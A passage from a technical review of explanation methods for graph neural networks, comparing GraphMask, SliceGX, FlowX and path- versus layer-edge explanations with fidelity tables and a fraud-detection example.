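| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 16.7% | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.8% | 28.7 |
| GraphMask fitted to each example | 26.2% | 41.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.5% | 90.8 |
| GraphMask trained across examples | 100.0% | 99.4 |

This caution also applies to AxiomPath-Convex and AxiomLayeredge, which optimise a separate selection for each prediction. A few paths or layer edges with a low KL divergence are enough to reproduce the change, but they may be only a small part of what the model used.

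GraphMask's results on larger models are consistent with this. In a three-layer model that answers questions from several documents, a mask trained across examples kept 27% of the messages, more than half of them in the first layer, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. When the researchers fitted the mask separately to each example, only 0.4% of the messages it kept were in the first layer and 91.0% were in the last. The mask trained across examples is more believable, because removing all the first-layer messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer.

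Schlichtkrull and colleagues also wanted to recover paths, which they consider one of the most natural ways to show a GNN's reasoning. They joined the kept layer edges into chains and found that most chains followed one of two patterns. Both begin with a step between mentions that have no other connection, followed by one or two steps between mentions that have matching text or appear in the same document. Chains are easy to identify because GraphMask either keeps or drops each layer edge, but a chain of kept edges shows only a route that information could have taken. The explanations may also not be concise, since the examples can have thousands of edges and 27% of those may still be hundreds.

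### SliceGX: explaining each layer's own prediction

In *SliceGX*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise GNN-LRP, GraphMask and FlowX for interpreting the intermediate layers only through the final prediction. Their method instead runs the first few layers, passes the result straight to the model's original output stage, and looks for a subgraph that explains this early prediction.

SliceGX's explanation is a connected set of nodes and the edges between them, not a set of layer edges. SliceGX adds nodes in pairs, favouring those that influence many others and have dissimilar vectors, then checks that the subgraph preserves or reverses the prediction. It labels the chosen nodes separately from those that only connect them to the target.

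Yu and colleagues prove that greedy selection reaches at least half of the best possible score. The score measures influence and diversity rather than faithfulness, so the selected explanation could still be less than half as faithful as the best one. The proof also replaces the original score with a similar one that counts overlapping influence more than once.

They compared the methods on the final layer of three-layer GCNs, using 100 nodes from each dataset. Better explanations have higher Fidelity+ and lower Fidelity−.

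| Method | Cora, Fidelity+ | Cora, Fidelity− | YelpChi, Fidelity+ | YelpChi, Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SliceGX | 0.712 | 0.053 | 0.501 | 0.129 |
| FlowX | 0.643 | 0.747 | 0.301 | 0.241 |
| GraphMask | 0.126 | 0.720 | 0.125 | 0.724 |

SliceGX had the best scores on all six datasets, and Yu and colleagues report that it ran 6 to 55 times faster than its competitors. But its explanations could contain up to 5% of a graph's nodes, or about 135 nodes on Cora and 2,300 on YelpChi. We can therefore learn little from these results about explanations small enough for a person to read.

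In one case study, a model wrongly classified a fraudulent review as harmless. Its predictions were right after one and two layers but wrong after three, and SliceGX traced the error to a harmless review three steps away. The paper suggests retraining the third layer or using a two-layer model.

The output stage learned to make predictions from third-layer vectors, so its predictions from first-layer vectors may mean little. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by accepting an explanation only if the early and final predictions agree. In the case study, however, the predictions from the first two layers disagree with the third, so the most useful example seems to break their own rule.

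### Paths and layer edges compared

Layer edges are fewer than paths only in deeper models, because the number of layer edges grows linearly with depth, while the number of paths can grow exponentially. The table gives both counts for two connected nodes with self-loops, including only the layer edges and paths that reach one of the nodes.

| Layers | Paths | Layer edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
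| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 38 |

For one node's prediction in a two-layer model, there are always more layer edges than paths, because each path has its own first-layer edge and the second-layer edges are additional. With 30 neighbours per node, there are 961 paths and 992 layer edges. Liu and Xie's main example has five altered paths and eight changed layer edges. Their node-classification experiments also use two-layer models, so switching to layer edges gave them more candidates to choose from.

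Liu and Xie place layer edges between paths and input edges in both fidelity and readability, again without a study of readers. For a similar reason, the second stage of *FSX* turns message-level scores into subgraphs, to meet people's need for structural explanations. Gui and colleagues take the opposite view and call message flows the fundamental building blocks of GNNs.

A clearer advantage of layer edges is that any selection of them can run as a model, so a user can test an explanation directly without assuming that the scores are additive. A set of paths can run this way only if its layer edges carry no unselected paths and no two paths need different weights for the same edge.

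Paths show whose information passed through a layer edge, which the edge's own score does not. In the three-node example, the second-layer edge from K to J scores 1.5, the sum of 3 from K's own features, −1 from L's and −0.5 from J's. A bank that sees only the 1.5 would know that account K made account J look more suspicious, but not that K's own behaviour was responsible or that L's behaviour made J look less suspicious. Adding the first-layer edges to the explanation would not show this either, because the edges from K to itself and from L to K did not change and so have no scores.

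A user can get both layer edges and paths, because Liu and Xie compute every path's contribution before they divide it among layer edges. A program could select layer edges, run them as a test, and list the largest paths through each one. For the edge from K to J, the list would begin with (K,K,J), which contributes 3.
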